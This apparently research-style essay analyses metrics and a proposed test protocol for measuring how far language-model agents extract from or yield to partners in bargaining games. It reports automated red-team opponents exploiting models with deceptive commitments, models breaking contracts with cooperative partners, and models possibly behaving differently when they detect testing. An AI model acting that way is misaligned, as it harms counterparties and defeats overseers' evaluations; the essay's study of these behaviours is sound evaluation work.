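The normalised score that Stastny and colleagues used allows for more than one standard of fairness. For a set of welfare functions w, it is

the largest value over all w of (w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (w(best outcome) − w(failure))

where failure is the outcome when the agents don't cooperate. A 9:1 split scores 10/10 if w is the total payoff, 9/25 if it is the Nash product and 1/5 if it is the smaller gain. The largest of these is 1. With total payoff in the set, the score is therefore the same as an efficiency score when the parties divide a fixed sum, and it catches neither the extracting nor the yielding agent.

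Taking the largest value avoids penalizing outcomes that some reasonable standard supports. In the asymmetric concert game, Bach (4 and 1) has the largest total and Stravinsky (2 and 2) has the largest minimum gain, so both score 1. Taking the lowest value instead would reduce the score of a 9:1 split to 0.2, but it would also reduce Bach's score to 0.5.

Removing total payoff from the set works better. With only the Nash product and the smaller gain, a 9:1 split scores 0.36 and Bach still scores 0.89. This version would detect the extracting agent with little penalty for reasonable disagreement. It would still rank yielding above resisting, because accepting the 9:1 split scores 0.36 and refusing it scores 0.

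*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* uses *altruistic regret*, the partner's shortfall from its worst efficient equilibrium, summed over all rounds. When the parties divide a sum of 10, that benchmark is 0, so none of the three agents fails. A tester could raise the benchmark to the fair amount, 5, but refusing a greedy demand would then score worse than making one. An extracting agent that leaves its partner 1 would have a regret of 4, while a resisting agent that refuses its partner's demand for 9 would leave that partner with nothing and have a regret of 5.

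*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation by contrast with the outcome that a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the others behave. A self-interested proposer would offer a pliable partner 1. Judged by the partner's payoff, the yielding and resisting agents' offers of 5 are therefore cooperative, and the extracting agent's offer is not. A self-interested responder would accept 1 from a proposer that never changes its offer. The yielding agent also accepts, but the resisting agent refuses, which leaves the proposer worse off. This measure would identify the extracting agent, but it too would penalise refusal.

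### Partners that search for weaknesses

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could protect themselves. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command European powers and fight over territories called supply centres. In the *Welfare Diplomacy* variant, each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. Everyone can do well by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to attack.

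Mukobi and colleagues measured the Nash welfare that each model achieved with copies of itself, then replaced one or two of the copies with exploiters. With one exploiter, exploitability is

(exploiter's payoff) − (the same player's payoff when everyone uses the tested model)

The measure is the largest result over a small selection of starting positions. With two exploiters, the result is the smaller of their two gains, so it is positive only if both profit.

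The exploiter begins by playing like a GPT-4 agent. After three years, or once the other players have ten or fewer units in total, it switches to a policy that other researchers trained for the ordinary, warlike version of the game. It seizes supply centres until it has taken more than ten or only two years remain, and then disarms to collect points.

GPT-4 achieved the highest Nash welfare of any language model in self-play, but a single exploiter could profit from it. The models disarmed beside aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks began. Mukobi and colleagues had first prompted language models to act as exploiters, but these were much less effective, and testing only with them would have underestimated the problem.

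In the ultimatum game, this test would flag only the yielding agent. Two yielding agents average 5 each, but a player could average 7 against a yielding agent by offering 1, so the yielding agent's exploitability is 2. The resisting agent's exploitability is 0. The extracting agent's is also 0, because a copy of it already offers 1 and no other policy would earn more against it. All three agents also have the same Nash welfare in self-play, 5 × 5 = 25, if the tester uses average payoffs. The extracting and resisting agents would therefore score the same on both measures.

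Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, automated the search for an exploiter. Their opponent is a language model, and nobody tells it which tricks to try. Over many rounds, a program generates variations on the opponent's current prompts and keeps those that earn the most from the tested model, which never changes.

In one of their games, two agents divide a sum of 100. Each has a private cost of 30, so the total surplus is 40. Either agent can make proposals. The last column gives an upper bound on the tested model's average gain, which is 40 minus the opponent's average gain.

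| Tested model | Opponent's gain before search | Opponent's gain after search | Tested model's gain, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 0.90 |

Before the search, the opponent got about half of the surplus, so a test with that opponent would suggest that all six models share equally. After the search, five of the models lost money on average. They were more than pliable, since even a pliable agent refuses a loss. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 53 for the opponent's gain.

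The opponent found tactics such as probing for limits, making extreme opening demands and giving deceptive commitments. Wang and colleagues turned the tested models' failures into short rules for their prompts, which blocked most of the attacks that had worked. A new search could still find other attacks. GPT-OSS-120B was also exploitable in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, where the greedy opponents were trained with reinforcement learning instead of prompt search.

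### Cooperativeness and altruism

In its guide for grant applicants, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is altruistic but exploitable, and the foundation doubts that anyone would deploy it in most real settings. The foundation wants agents that promote mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present, and cites Mukobi and colleagues' test as an example. It also notes that a tendency to punish can support cooperation or cause conflict, depending on context.

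The guide separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent that offers 5 shows a cooperative tendency if it does so because it prefers to be fair, but not if it does so because it hasn't realised that its partner would accept 1.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes measuring agents' properties one at a time. Her list includes whether an agent actively looks for Pareto improvements and, separately, how easily others can exploit it. An efficiency score is relevant to the first property, but it can improve even as the agent becomes easier to exploit. The list does not include how much an agent takes from a partner that would accept anything. Altruism comes closest, since a proposer that offers such a partner 5 gives up 4 it could have kept. Tilli does not claim that every property on the list is desirable.

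### Two numbers for each agent

Two measurements distinguish the three example agents: what an agent keeps when it proposes to a yielding partner, and what it gets when it responds to a proposer that knows its policy. The table adds a fourth agent, which demands 9 when proposing but refuses any offer below 5 when responding.

| Agent | Keeps as proposer | Gets as responder |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting | 9 | 1 |
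| Yielding | 5 | 1 |
| Resisting | 5 | 5 |
| Demands 9, refuses less than 5 | 9 | 5 |

A tester has to report the numbers for the two roles separately, because they average 5 for both the extracting and the resisting agent. The extracting agent gains as much in one role as it loses in the other.

A high score can also reflect extraction, since a responder could score 9 by refusing to accept less. If 5 is fair, a first number above 5 indicates extraction, and a second number below 5 indicates exploitability.

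The proposer also has to know, or be able to find out, that its partner is pliable. Otherwise an offer of 5 may only be a precaution against refusal, as it seems to be for many people in the ultimatum game. If the proposer knows and still offers 5, the tester can run the game again and instruct it to earn as much as possible. If it then offers 1, it could have taken more the first time and chose not to, but if it still offers 5, it may not understand the game.

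*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports two similar results for customers and suppliers that can break their contracts. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol earned more as suppliers than a cooperative reference agent did, but only by frequently breaking their contracts with a cooperative customer, in up to 42% of games. When their partners defected, language models retaliated in 89.5–100% of the relevant games. The models resemble the fourth agent in the table, because they take advantage of cooperative partners but don't let others take advantage of them. Ranking them by profit would not have shown that they exploit cooperative partners.

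### A test protocol

A fuller test would use several kinds of partner, with the agent in both roles:

- Yielding partners, whose policy the agent knows, show how much it takes when nothing stops it.
- Resisting partners with different minimum demands show whether it can still reach deals, including with partners whose idea of fairness differs a little from its own.
- Adaptive partners, which can practise against the agent, show how much others can take from it.
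- Partners with whom no profitable deal exists, as in TERMS-Bench, show whether it can walk away.

The proposer must also lose something when its offer is refused. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, tested models on scenarios that they called ultimatum games, but the proposer kept its share after a refusal. They chose this version, the impunity game, because they found it hard to write convincing reasons for the proposer to lose its share too.

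The tester should then present every possible offer many times to measure how often the agent accepts each one. Suppose a fair split gives the proposer 5 and an unfair offer lets the proposer keep x. As in the probabilistic rule, the unfair offer is unprofitable if the agent accepts it less than 5/x of the time. The table applies this limit to an invented agent.

| Offer to the agent | Limit on acceptance | Agent accepts | Proposer's average |
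|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 63% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 71% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 83% | 90% | 5.4 |
| 5 | none | 100% | 5.0 |

A tester who tried only 9:1 and 8:2 would conclude that this agent resists well. But a proposer that knows the full policy offers 4, and the agent then averages 3.6 instead of 5. The policy exceeds the limit only at an offer of 4, and detecting this takes many trials. With 20 trials at that offer, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, too large to distinguish 90% from 83%. With 100 trials, it falls to 3 points.

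Single offers can't show how an agent responds when a proposer returns with a slightly better offer after each refusal. Wording also matters. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 models earned less when the partner's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when they were uninformative, with losses of 0.9% to 6.3% of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. An adaptive partner should therefore be free to choose the order of its offers and what it says about them.

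This protocol still uses efficiency to choose between agents with the same two numbers. For example, a firm responder and one that uses the probabilistic rule both get 5 from a proposer that knows their policies, but the probabilistic responder loses fewer deals with stubborn proposers.

### Objections to the two-number test

Any fair reference point is open to dispute, but the two numbers don't depend on one. A tester can record that a proposer keeps 9 without deciding what is fair. The tester needs a reference point only to judge whether 9 is too much, and a range is often enough. When a regulation caps the second party's payoff at 5, the two bargaining solutions give it 5 and about 3.3. A tester could treat any offer between these as reasonable and still object to an offer of 1. The drawback is that if a proposer knows an agent will accept anything in the range, it will offer only about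 3.3.

Gains that aren't sums of money are harder to compare. Liu, Gu and colleagues rescored the same AgenticPay deals, assuming that further improvements in the non-price terms are worth less and less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then moved ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Nash product, 0.071 to 0.068. Tests that use only money avoid this problem, but they can't show whether an agent finds trades across several terms.

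A second objection is that an agent may owe a good price to the person it represents. In a commercial version of TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 as a merchant, while the best simple program that conceded at a fixed rate earned $48,776, so a merchant would understandably prefer Claude.

The responder's number creates no conflict, because getting 5 instead of 1 benefits the person the agent represents. That person may not notice when their agent concedes too much, as Project Deal showed. The proposer's number does create a conflict, because an agent that offers 5 to a pliable partner gives up 4 it could have kept. Some owners will want that money. A test can't settle whether they should have it, but it can show them and the people on the other side what the agent does. Tilli notes that when there are strong commercial incentives to give agents a property, the practical question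 may be how to limit the risks from agents that have it.

The test gives no credit for refusing, only for what the agent earns from a partner that foresees the refusal. An agent that refuses everything gets 0 as a responder. One that refuses out of spite could still get 5 if its refusals happen to stop at the fair amount, so the test doesn't identify motives. The acceptance curve would show refusals of fair offers, and the resisting partners would expose an agent that can't compromise over small differences.

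The second number also depends on the assumption that proposers adapt, and many of an agent's real partners may not. The test report should therefore also include the agent's results with fixed partners.

Finally, models may detect that they are being tested. Tilli cites evidence that language models change their behaviour when they do, and expects this to be a particular problem in simulations that look unlike their normal work. Well-known games also appear in training data. If a model keeps 9 in an obvious test, it will probably do so elsewhere, but keeping 5 may be a response to the test rather than its usual behaviour.

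Testers can hide the game inside an ordinary purchase or contract, though this can accidentally change the incentives. When Chan and colleagues had a language model write dictator-game and ultimatum-game scenarios, human reviewers accepted only 29% of them. Newer models should write better ones, but testers would still have to check that each scenario gives both sides the intended payoffs.
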